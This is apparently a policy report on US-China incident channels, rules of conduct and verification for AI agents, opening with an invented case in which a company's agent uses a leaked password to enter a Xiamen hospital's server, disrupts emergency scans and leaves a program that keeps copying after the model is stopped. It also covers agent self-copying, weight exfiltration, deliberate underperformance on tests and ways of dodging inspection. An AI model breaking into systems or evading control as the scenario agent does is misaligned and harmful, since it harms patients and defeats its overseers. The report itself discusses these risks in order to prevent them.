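This invented case assumes that both governments have set up the desks described above. At 2 a.m. on a Saturday in Xiamen (1 p.m. on Friday in Washington), a Seattle company's agent is filling in a table of drug-trial results. One hospital's figures are missing, so the agent finds a password that a contractor left in public code and uses it to log in to the hospital's research server.

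By hour 2, the agent is copying thousands of files to search them for the figures. The copying overloads storage that the server shares with the radiology department, so doctors in the emergency room can't open their scans. A technician restarts the machine. The agent treats the interruption like any other error and installs a program that resumes the copying automatically.

At hour 4 the technician notices an account that nobody recognises, sending data to a rented server in Virginia. The hospital reports this within the hour. By hour 6 investigators in Beijing know that medical files were stolen in the middle of the night and sent to an American server, and they suspect spies. Around the same time, a monitoring system in Seattle flags the agent for its unusual downloads.

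An engineer stops the model at hour 7. The small program in Xiamen keeps running because it is ordinary software that doesn't need the model. The company's lawyers spend most of the next three hours discussing whether calling the government would amount to a confession. At hour 10, just before midnight in Washington, the company calls the American desk. The officer there checks the incident against the trigger and finds that it qualifies, because the agent entered a foreign hospital's systems without permission and part of what it left behind is still running. At hour 11 she sends the first message, with the server's address, the account name, the program's location and the engineer's number.

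The Chinese desk acknowledges the message within ten minutes. Hospital staff find the program at the location given in the message and delete it, and the scans are back by hour 13. The investigators find that the addresses match the hospital's records, which makes an accident more plausible but doesn't prove it. At hour 15 Beijing asks whether the agent copied patients' records and whether it entered any other Chinese network. The American desk replies at hour 19 that the agent copied 3,100 files, some with patients' names, and that the company has found no sign of it elsewhere. The company has locked the files away and will delete them once the Chinese investigators have a list. At hour 24 the American desk sends its fuller report, and the two sides set a date for their engineers to talk.

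The company took ten of the 11 hours before the first message: six to notice the agent, one to stop it and three to decide to call. A faster line between Washington and Beijing could have saved an hour at most. Legal protection for early reports might have saved two or three hours, and better monitoring in Seattle might have saved up to six.

The company in this story was also quick. If it had needed four days, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack, no American warning would have come in the first 24 hours, and Beijing would have spent that time building a case for espionage. But Chinese investigators had the address of the server in Virginia by hour 6. If the Chinese desk had sent it to Washington and asked "Is this yours?", the American desk could have asked the firm that rents out the server who the customer was, and might have reached the Seattle engineer within an hour or two.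 Asking would have required Beijing to disclose the break-in at one of its hospitals to the government it suspected of carrying it out.

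## Writing rules of conduct for AI agents

The incident channel is for use after an agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems. Rules of conduct would be meant to prevent the break-in, or at least to settle in advance who has to stop the agent. Limits on what American companies may build are very unlikely because Trump opposes global regulation. But rivals have sometimes agreed on how to behave when they meet without limiting what either of them owns. The United States and the Soviet Union did this at sea in 1972, and the United States and China tried something similar in 2014, with less success.

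### The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships routinely harassed each other. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days. Washington proposed talks in March 1968, and two months later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Moscow accepted the proposal in November 1970, and the two navies' leaders signed the agreement in May 1972.

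The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) lists the agreement's main rules. Ships had to stay out of each other's formations and use recognised signals when manoeuvring close together. Vessels watching the other fleet had to keep a safe distance. Neither side could simulate attacks on the other's ships, shine lights at their bridges or launch objects towards them, and pilots could not perform aerobatics overhead. Each side also had to give three to five days' notice of actions likely to endanger ships or aircraft. A captain could directly observe another ship's violations of almost all these rules, and none of the rules limited how many ships or weapons a navy could have.

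Naval attachés in the two capitals passed on complaints, and delegations met once a year to review them. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents around the *Harlan County*, an American ship observing Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review meeting, due in Moscow in May. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon lawyer argued that Moscow could call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the meeting was the right place to complain anyway. The Americans went, declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital and raised the incidents.

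Most of the evidence that the agreement worked comes from the navies themselves. John Lehman, the US Navy Secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Two years earlier he had said that when the Americans complained at a review about a pattern of harassment, it stopped, and that the Americans in turn had changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had an interest in praising his own navy's agreement, and better relations in the 1970s would probably have reduced incidents without it. But relations were very bad again by 1983, so the continued improvement is some evidence that the agreement helped.

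The 1972 rules worked less well where Washington and Moscow disagreed about the law. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters Moscow considered its own. The rules covered the high seas, and the two governments needed a separate understanding in 1989 to settle which ships could pass near a coast.

### Why the memoranda of 2014 did less

China long opposed a similar agreement because it implied that China and the United States were adversaries like the Cold War powers, according to a report carried by PACOM, the American military command for the Pacific. A near miss helped change this in August 2014, when a Chinese fighter flew dangerously close to an American P-8 patrol plane. The National Interest's *MOUs* credits the incident with pushing Washington to get results before a summit that November. The two defence ministries signed one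 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another on behaviour when their ships and aircraft meet. In 2015 they added rules for encounters between aircraft.

The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) cites collision rules, an aviation convention and a naval code that both countries had already accepted. Writing them down together did little harm, but it did not settle the underlying dispute, in which China wanted American surveillance flights and ships to stay away from its coast and the United States insisted on its right to be there. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) argues that most encounters were therefore deliberate, and rules against accidents don't prevent those. The text was also non-binding. Pilots were to follow the 2015 rules "to the extent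 practicable when compatible with mission requirements", so a pilot whose mission was to drive the other aircraft away could depart from them.

The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. This is only the American count, and nobody knows how many collisions the rules prevented. The review process was also weaker than the US-Soviet one. China suspended the yearly maritime safety meetings, along with other talks, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, whereas the American navy had gone to Moscow in 1980 despite the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

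The Soviet and American fleets followed each other around the world, so each benefited when the other showed restraint. Off China's coast, the Americans do nearly all the close surveillance and the Chinese do nearly all the intercepting. AI agents are more like the Soviet-American case, since companies in both countries send them across the internet. A rule that mainly restrained one country's agents would probably fail as the 2014 memoranda did.

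### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre adapted the 1972 agreement to military machines in a 2021 paper for CNAS, a Washington think tank. They were worried about drones, ships and vehicles that operate for long periods without contact with a commander. If one of them crosses a border or opens fire, the other side can't tell whether someone ordered it or the software failed, and it may be impossible to call the machine back.

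Under their "international autonomous incidents agreement", militaries would accept rules for how such machines behave near each other's forces, and share information about where they plan to use them. Officers would meet to resolve questions, and might also have a hotline for incidents in progress. The two researchers also suggested marking the machines with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and keeping them out of certain areas.

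An outsider can't inspect a drone's code but can watch what the drone does, so each side could check for itself whether the other's machines followed the rules. Horowitz and Scharre also wanted rules that a country would hurt itself by breaking. For example, each government could announce that its autonomous ships will fire only if someone fires at them, so neither side would have a reason to shoot first unless it wanted a war.

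During the First World War, the old law of naval warfare set conditions for attacking merchant ships that submarines could meet only by surfacing, where they were easy to sink. Navies abandoned the rule because following it would have made a powerful new weapon nearly useless. AI agents are at least as attractive to their owners as submarines were, so a rule that takes away most of the agents' usefulness is unlikely to last.

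The authors presented all this as a preliminary idea for study, and noted that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, had also recommended the 1972 agreement as a model in 2020. Horowitz renewed the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and suggested building on existing US-China talks about incidents at sea. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* gives a reason to update the old rules. A Russian fighter dumped fuel on a drone and flew in front of it, which would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But the article also reports that in scenario exercises, such measures seemed of little use once a full-blown crisis had begun.

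### Where software agents differ from ships

Horowitz and Scharre's best argument, that outsiders can watch a machine's behaviour, applies only partly to software. Outsiders can identify a warship by its flag, but an agent's traffic looks much like anyone else's. The hospital in Xiamen could see in its records that something had copied thousands of files, but not whose agent had done it.

AI agents also differ from ships that meet on the high seas, where both have a right to be, because every computer belongs to someone. An agent that enters a foreign server without permission is more like a ship that has docked in a foreign harbour without permission, and the server's owner will want it gone however well it behaves. Public websites are the nearest equivalent to the high seas.

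A navy can discipline its captains, but most AI agents are run by companies and private individuals, not governments. To keep any promise about agents, a government would have to instruct its country's developers and cloud companies. It has little control over someone who runs an open-weight model at home.

Finally, a captain who has read the rules remembers them, but an agent's instructions may disappear when the harness summarises its working memory, or an attacker may replace them. Engineers need to build the rules into the software around the model, where the agent can't drop or override them.

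The practice of reviewing incidents together transfers best to AI agents. Engineers from both countries could meet once a year, as the naval officers did, to go over records of the past year's cases and change the rules that failed.

### What China already requires of agents

China's main document on agents is a set of Implementation Opinions that three agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued on 8 May 2026. In China, such opinions set out policy for officials and companies, and regulators then write the detailed rules. The opinions are influential but don't set fines themselves.

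Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates the text, under which developers are to separate decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The user keeps the final say, and the agent must not exceed what the user authorised. In sensitive fields, regulators will decide where companies may use agents and can require companies to register, test and recall products. For entertainment and office work, companies will mainly assess themselves. The text also calls for research on digital identities for agents and on ways to trace their actions.

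In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official said the Opinions were issued because agents' autonomy and high permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The official also cited a government target, set in August 2025, for more than 70% adoption of agents and similar products by 2027. Regulators therefore have to make agents safer while promoting their widespread use.

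Some binding rules apply to agents because they apply to AI services generally. Caixin Global lists algorithm registration, compulsory safety assessments and a 2025 national standard for labelling AI-generated content. A revised official AI safety framework, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its principles, but the framework is only guidance.

### What the United States asks of developers

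The United States has no comparable federal rules. In February 2026 NIST's testing centre, CAISI, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering identity, security and how agents work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a separate NIST concept paper on how to identify agents and decide what they may do. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued that work in October as part of a NIST series. In November NIST (2026) published a draft vocabulary of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December.

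The most useful text for a negotiator is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). Its ten voluntary practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, checking containment before restarting and notifying the government. The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's controls.

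That definition leaves out hijacked agents, because an attacker did instruct them. The distinction makes sense for a laboratory studying its own model, but the owner of a damaged server can't tell on the first day whether the agent was hijacked or acted without instructions, so a rule between governments should cover both cases.

| Document | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI safety framework, version 2.0 | September 2025 | Guidance |
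| China's Implementation Opinions on agents | May 2026 | Official policy, with detailed rules to follow |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | February 2026 | Programme for voluntary standards |
| US key practices for training and testing agents | October 2026 | Voluntary |
| NIST's vocabulary of attacks on agents | November 2026 | Draft, for reference |

The two countries differ greatly in how much they require by law, but engineers in both want to know which agent is acting, who authorised it and how to stop it when it goes too far. Sheehan's "safety in parallel" would let each government write a shared rule into its own system, as a regulation in China and perhaps as a voluntary standard in the United States. Beijing might reasonably question whether a voluntary American standard is a fair exchange for a compulsory Chinese one.

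### Six candidate rules

The two governments could start from these drafts:

1. An agent that acts on other people's systems carries an identifier that leads to a responsible person or organisation.
2. A person approves any action that could kill or injure someone, or do serious damage that nobody can undo.
3. No agent enters the systems of a hospital, power grid or nuclear command without the owner's permission.
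4. Developers test dangerous abilities only on computers with no connection to the outside world.
5. No agent copies itself onto a machine, or starts another agent there, without permission from the machine's owner and its own operator.
6. A government that learns of a runaway agent operating from its territory acts promptly to stop it.

The record of rules of conduct at sea suggests that a rule for AI agents has better prospects if each country can see when the other breaks it, if breaking it also hurts the country that does so, and if it restrains both countries about equally.

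### Tracing an agent to a responsible party

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Lazar, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety can't depend on the model alone and that outside systems are needed to shape how agents deal with institutions and other actors. An identifier for agents is one of the simplest of these systems, and China's Opinions propose platforms where developers would register agents.

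A registrar would check who the developer or user is, then issue the agent a pair of digital keys. The harness would keep one key secret and use it to sign every request the agent sends. A website could check the signature with the other key, which is public. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests in a similar way since 2025. Anyone could read the agent's identifier, but only the registrar could match it to a name, as with a car's number plate.

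Suppose 1,000 agents visit a hospital's server in a day, and ten of them are hostile. If 90% of the honest agents sign their requests and none of the hostile ones do, investigators have 109 unsigned visits to examine instead of 1,000, though they still have to work out which ten were hostile.

Americans would object to a Chinese registry that could show Beijing who uses which agent. China would worry that American registrars might refuse its agents and so shut them out of much of the web. Each country could instead run its own registry and answer questions only about incidents. Someone running an open-weight model could still leave the identifier off, as a criminal or a spy certainly would, and a runaway agent might steal another agent's key.

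### Approval by a person

The harness would hold back certain commands, such as deleting a database or opening a valve, until a person approved them on a separate device. This rule comes almost directly from the three kinds of decision in China's Opinions. The approval should apply only to the exact command shown, so that the agent can't get permission for one action and then carry out another.

Washington would probably object to a foreign government having a say in how American products work. Beijing has its adoption target to meet, and might also want "serious damage" to include the spread of banned political material.

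Someone who has already approved 200 requests in a day will be tired and won't check the next one carefully. A developer can also split a serious action into steps that look harmless, as the hackers who used Claude in 2025 did with their attacks. A rule requiring human approval helps prevent accidents but does almost nothing to stop people with bad intentions. The hackers' campaign would have satisfied such a rule, because people approved the break-ins.

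### Places agents must not enter

Horowitz and Scharre proposed areas closed to autonomous weapons, and Xiao's protected categories of infrastructure apply a similar idea to cyberspace. The phrase "without the owner's permission" matters because hospitals and power companies use their own agents.

The practical problem is letting an agent know what kind of system it has reached. The governments could give developers a list of network addresses for their harnesses to block, but that would also be a list of targets. Scrambling the addresses with a one-way code wouldn't hide them, because there are only about 4.3 billion possible addresses of the older, still common type, and a fast computer could try them all within minutes. A better option would be for each hospital's systems to return a standard signal that tells agents to leave. The International Committee of the Red Cross has been developing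 a digital version of its emblem for a similar purpose. Nuclear command systems should have no route from the public internet at all, so for them the rule is mainly a promise by both governments not to try to get in.

Both militaries would object to giving up access to power grids they might want to disrupt in a war. Taiwan is another difficulty, because Washington would want Taiwanese hospitals and power companies protected, particularly after the attack of July 2026, and Beijing would refuse any text that seemed to treat Taiwan as a country. The main loophole is indirect access, since an agent can stay out of a hospital's network and still disable the company that stores the hospital's records. This rule addresses a grave danger but has the poorest prospects of the six.

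### Testing in isolation

The American key practices are the closest existing model for this rule, and the July incidents are the argument for it. A properly isolated test has no route to the internet. Engineers load copies of any software or web pages the agent needs, give it fake passwords, and record its actions on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. Before each run, a program inside the test environment tries to contact the outside world, and if it succeeds, the test doesn't start. That check would probably have caught the mistake that left Anthropic's tests connected.

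The rule needs little outside enforcement, because an escaped agent can damage its own laboratory first. It also hinders development relatively little. Some agents need practice on the live web, but few need it while their safeguards are off.

American officials might fear that agreeing to the rule would lead China to ask to see inside American laboratories. Chinese officials might call the rule a response to American failures and dislike being asked to pay for it, especially if Washington decided which abilities count as dangerous. A developer could evade the rule by calling a test a pilot project. An honest developer might also wrongly judge a test harmless, as could easily happen when an agent is only looking up statistics. The wording should therefore cover any test with reduced safeguards, whatever the agent's task.

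### Copying without permission

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Later that year, researchers at Fudan University reported that agents instructed to copy themselves produced working copies in 50% of trials with one open-weight model and 90% with another. In November 2026, the World Internet Conference report listed self-replication among the catastrophic risks.

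The best defence for a closed model is to slow down any copying of its file out of the data centre. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Copying it out over a connection of one gigabit per second would take a little over two hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the machines that store the model to a hundredth of that speed, the copy takes about nine days, which gives people time to notice.

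This doesn't work for open-weight models, because an agent can download a copy of itself from a public website. The rule would then depend on the companies that rent out computers, which could refuse to start an agent unless a verified customer had requested and paid for it.

According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts doubt American scenarios in which agents get around their limits and acquire more resources, because people can still impose computing quotas, spending limits and access permissions. The same controls would help prevent unauthorised copying, so these doubts shouldn't be an obstacle unless Beijing sees the rule as an attack on open-weight models. American companies would want to be sure the rule allows ordinary products in which one agent starts several others, which it does if the operator and the machine's owner have agreed.

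A user might unknowingly give that agreement in the small print of a contract. An agent can also continue its work without copying itself, by leaving behind an ordinary program, as in the Xiamen story. The governments could extend the rule to cover such programs.

### The duty to stop a runaway agent

This rule has the oldest source. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning. The court held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. The 2015 promises to answer requests for help followed a similar principle.

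A government that receives a warning would pass the addresses to the company hosting the machines or running the model. The company should first disconnect the machines from the network, which stops the damage, and then copy their memory and disks for investigators before switching them off. If the agent uses a closed model, the developer can also cancel the account. The governments could set a deadline of a few hours for disconnecting the machines.

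The United States would point out that its officials usually need a court order to make a company shut down a customer's server, though many companies would do it voluntarily. It would also fear that Beijing might describe a dissident's website as a runaway agent. A request should therefore include records of the damage that the hosting company can check against its own records. China would probably object that Washington would use a stream of requests to build a public case against it.

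A government can always say that it looked and found nothing, and the agent may have moved to a server in a third country. But the victim can see whether the attack stops, so outsiders can judge compliance with this rule more easily than with the other five. The rule also avoids the question of who sent the agent, which the two governments may never settle.

| Rule | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection | Main loophole | Prospects |
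|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable agents | A Chinese registry could expose users | American registrars could exclude Chinese agents | Leaving the identifier off | Fair, through standards |
| Approval by a person | Foreign control over product design | Slows adoption | Careless approval, or approval by an attacker | Fair, for accidents |
| Protected systems | Limits military options | The same, and Taiwan | Attacking a supplier | Poor |
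| Isolated tests | May lead to inspections | Makes China pay for American failures | Calling a test something else | Good |
| No unauthorised copying | Could restrict ordinary products | Could restrict open-weight models | Leaving a program behind | Good, if narrow |
| Duty to stop | Needs court orders; open to abuse | Requests could become accusations | Claiming to have found nothing | Good |

Isolated tests and the duty to stop are the best pair of rules to begin with, because isolation makes an escape less likely and stopping limits the damage if one happens. Later sections of any agreement would have to cover proof of compliance, since an outsider can't easily see whether a test was isolated.

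### Human control of weapons

Neither president has approved any of those six drafts. Human control of weapons has at least partial presidential approval, and the two statements on it differ greatly in wording and weight.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026, according to Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Nuclear | All |
| What people must do | Keep control of the decision to use them | Be "involved" |
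| Who announced it | Both governments, in writing | The US Treasury Secretary, on television |
| Agreed text | The two published accounts match closely | None made public |

The Lima statement is narrow and fairly clear, and both governments gave up little by making it. Horowitz and Scharre predicted in 2021 that most countries would sign such a promise only if it already matched their plans, and that cheating by another country would therefore do fairly little harm.

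The statement leaves an important gap because it covers the decision but not the information behind it. A president who launches missiles because an AI system wrongly reported an attack has kept only formal control. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a malfunction. Horowitz suggests the two countries might also agree on human involvement in early warning. American policy in 2022 already required a person in the loop for actions critical to "informing" a president's nuclear decisions and to carrying them out.

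China may find that harder to accept. Horowitz argues that a country is more likely to automate dangerously if it doubts that its weapons would survive a first strike, because a machine could order retaliation after the leaders were dead. China may have more reason for such doubts than the US because its arsenal is much smaller, although it has been growing quickly.

Bessent's account of Shenzhen is far broader, and he described the agreement in several ways in one interview. According to AsiaOne, he said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human being involved. A rule for every military decision would affect the defensive guns on American warships, which can detect and fire at incoming missiles automatically. Limiting the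 rule to the start of major operations would leave it with almost no effect, since no government is known to let software start one. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who launches a thousand drones and never sees a target is still involved.

China's account doesn't confirm any of these versions. Xinhua's single sentence on AI doesn't mention weapons or armies. According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them.

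Bessent may still be right. Xinhua's reports of these meetings leave out a lot, and Xi's call for human control is broad enough to include weapons. But officers who plan operations can't follow a promise they know only from an American television interview. The two governments haven't yet treated Bessent's words as settled, as they have the Lima wording.

Three CNAS researchers recommended in Breaking Defense's *To compete with China on military AI, US should set the standards* that Trump and Xi have their governments work out how to put the Lima statement into practice. At their planned meeting in Miami, the presidents could ask for that and publish one sentence in both languages about what they agreed in Shenzhen. A modest sentence would do: "A person with the authority to refuse must approve the start of any major military operation that uses AI." Officials can't usefully argue about what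 "major" means until China says publicly that there is an agreement.

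## Checking whether the rules are kept

Each government will want to know whether the other's developers follow any rules the two agree on. The promises in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* cover a dialogue and an incident channel but no checks. The channel hardly needs checks, because a caller soon learns whether anyone answers. But a rule that developers test dangerous abilities only on isolated computers would need them, because nobody outside a laboratory can see whether its test machines are connected to the internet.

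### Why agents are harder to inspect than missiles

Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia gave every missile a unique number, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. Their hosts could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned how many there were without seeing the design. A missile takes months to build and can be in only one place at a time.

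Large data centres are also fairly easy to find, because they are big and use a lot of power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who drafted a treaty on superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judged that sites with 100,000 AI chips are easy to locate and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They were unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and thought fewer than 100 chips might be difficult to find.

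An agent can run on far fewer chips. A trillion-parameter model of about 1,000 gigabytes fits on a single server with eight H200 chips, which have about 1,130 gigabytes of memory combined. The draft treaty would require monitoring only for groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (an older Nvidia chip), so it would not cover that server. If the model is open-weight, its owner can copy it to another server within hours. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public.

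The most capable agents may be hidden because the company that built them keeps them from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write that a foreign government could roughly judge the ability of widely used AI from its effects on the economy. But they warn that it would be hard to detect the use of AI for AI development or hacking, and agents are very good at both.

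Agents also change more often than missiles do. A developer can give an agent a new tool or remove an approval step in an afternoon, so an inspection report may be out of date within a week.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful, concluding that enough preparation could reduce the difficulties to levels that nuclear inspectors have handled before. But that conclusion is about AI development on thousands of specialised chips, which resembles a missile site much more than an agent on one server does.

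### Three things to check

"Our agents are safe" is too vague for anyone to check. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a group that includes American and Chinese researchers, discuss how to turn such goals into concrete claims. For agents, a claim can concern:

- what the model can do, such as breaking into a hospital's network
- what safeguards surround it, such as a harness that blocks the attempt
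- what deployed agents actually did

Evidence about one of these is not much use for judging the others. If a model can break into a hospital but its harness reliably prevents it, a test of the model alone would make the product look more dangerous than it is. A year of clean records doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because it may never have been asked to try.

### Published results and parallel tests

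The simplest method is to read what developers publish. California's law on frontier AI works partly this way. Companies disclose evidence about their risks and precautions, and government bodies can verify the claims, according to GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Published results can describe a model's abilities and safeguards, and they expose few secrets because the company decides what to include. For the same reason, Scher and Thiergart say a developer's own test results provide "very little confidence" by themselves. A company can run a test ten times and report the best result, or leave out the tests that went badly.

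The two governments could get better evidence by running the same tests separately. They would agree on the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts and the scoring. Testers in each country would then run the tests on their own country's models, and the two sides would exchange scores. The scores could show how easily planted instructions can mislead an agent, or whether it stops when its harness denies permission.

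Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, wants such tests to be public and standardised. Taylor set up CAISI, the American testing office, and now runs an AI company. Public tests are easy to compare, but secret ones are harder to train for. Secret tests also require each side to trust the other not to pass them on to its own companies.

American testers could check many of the Chinese scores by downloading the models and testing them, but Chinese testers would have to trust an American company's statement that the model it tested is the one its customers use.

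Cryptography may help with that problem. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype described in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. A company publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights, a short code that identifies the file without revealing it. The company can then attach to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, but making one takes 70 to 95 times as much chip time as producing the reply.

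A company could feasibly prove which model wrote a small share of its replies. If an inspector chose one reply in a thousand at random after the company had sent it, the proofs would add 7% to 9.5% to the chip time. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. For rules on agents, the proofs would show which model wrote a command but not whether the harness carried it out. They also wouldn't reveal whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test of dangerous skills.

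### A joint test on a neutral model

If an American laboratory finds that attackers hijack its agent in 30% of attempts and a Chinese laboratory reports 45% for its own agent, the Chinese agent may be less secure, or the Chinese testers may have better attacks. The two laboratories can find out which by testing the same open-weight model, perhaps one from a third country. They would compare cryptographic hashes to make sure they had the same file.

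Suppose each tester makes 1,000 attempts and they again get 30% and 45%. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large, so it must come from how the testers ran the test. They can then compare their harnesses and scoring until the results agree. An international network of government testing institutes has already run joint tests of this kind.

The exercise does not expose any company's model, though each side learns something about the other's testing skills. It also does not show whether either country is keeping a rule. But without it, each government could dismiss the other's later results as bad measurement.

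### Sampling activity logs

Logs are the most direct evidence of what deployed agents did, because they record what each agent read, which commands it gave and who approved them. Nobody could read every log from a large company, but a fairly small random sample will reveal a common problem.

Suppose 1% of agent sessions break a rule, and an inspector checks 300 sessions picked at random. Each has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. That chance is almost the same whether the company ran 100,000 sessions or 100 million.

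Sampling works much less well for rare disasters than for frequent breaches, such as skipped approvals. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the model broke into a real organisation's systems in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a sample of 300 logs would have only a 1.3% chance of including such a run, and the inspector would need about 70,000 logs for a 95% chance. The inspector also has to recognise a breach in the logs. An inspector who misses half of all breaches has a 78% chance of finding one in the original example, not 95%.

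The calculation fails if the company chooses the logs. A company with a million sessions, 10,000 of them in breach, can hand over 300 that comply, and the inspector will then find no breaches. More subtly, the company could delete 90% of the sessions in breach and let the inspector sample 300 of the rest. That leaves 1,000 breaches among 991,000 sessions, so the inspector has only a 26% chance of finding one.

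Fingerprints can make it harder for a company to alter its logs unnoticed. At the end of each session, the company would send the inspector a fingerprint of the log that reveals nothing about the log's contents. Months later, the inspector would pick 300 fingerprints at random and ask for the logs behind them. If the company had changed a single word in a log, its fingerprint would no longer match.

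The company could still write a false log or never register the session. The inspector could catch some of this by using outside records. If agents sign their requests, for example, a hospital's website will have its own record of each signed visit, and the inspector can ask the company for the matching session.

Logs expose more secrets than any of the methods above, because they contain customers' emails, medical details and business plans. Neither government would let the other's officials read them. A domestic auditor could instead read a sample and send the other government only the totals, such as "300 sessions, four without the required approval". For American logs, Beijing would have to trust an American auditor, but it could help choose the sample. Each government would commit to a secret random number before seeing the other's, and the two numbers together would determine which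 logs the auditor opens, so that neither government nor the company could steer the choice.

### Auditors and insiders

Auditors can check safeguards that test scores don't reflect. To check that a test environment is isolated, they would visit the laboratory, trace the network connections and watch engineers run a program that tries to reach the internet. They wouldn't need to see the model's weights, but they would learn the layout of the laboratory's network, which would be useful to a spy. They could also compare the harness in use with the one the company submitted for testing.

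Employees know about things that a company doesn't show its auditors, which is why Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be critical if governments need verification soon. Neither requires new technology. A working paper from RAND, an American research institute, also considers whistleblower programmes ready to use. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that the programmes' effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are.

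A Chinese or American engineer who told the other country's government about a secret test could be charged with spying. It would be safer for employees to report to their own government, which would protect them and tell the other government only that a rule had been broken. This would help catch companies that deceive their governments, but not a government that is itself involved.

### Monitoring chips and computing

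Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns computing, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking a party's claims about how it uses its chips and checking that it has no secret ones. Owners could first register their chips. Data centres could then send auditors anonymous reports of how much computing each customer used. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) adds random electronic challenges to individual chips, which reveal only whether a chip is busy.

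Other methods check what the chips are doing. An inspector could repeat a small part of a declared job on trusted machines and compare the results. Engineers could also attach a sealed device to each chip to check the chip's work against the owner's declaration and disable the chip if someone tampered with it. Researchers call one family of such devices FlexHEGs, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.

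Scher and Thiergart rated each method's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to design and put into use.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Locating chips by how fast they answer a signal | High | 2–4 years |
| Proof that the model in use is the one tested | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Sealed devices added to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

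"High" means that they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year. They had low confidence in most of the figures. They also assumed political will comparable to America's after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and nothing like that exists between Washington and Beijing today.

The estimates date from November 2024, and the wait hasn't clearly shortened since. In 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on monitoring features built into chips, and still thought they were two to five years away. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary published on 1 December by a self-described non-expert, says the technical tools still aren't ready. A treaty to pause AI training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying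 on inspectors and satellites.

Companies are building prototypes of verification tools. Amodo, an engineering firm, is working on a system that reruns parts of a computing job on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* also describes a test site run by another company, Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Amodo's system and the checks tested at Lucid's site would both let an inspector confirm a narrow claim while the company being inspected keeps its weights and data private, much as the covers on the warheads did.

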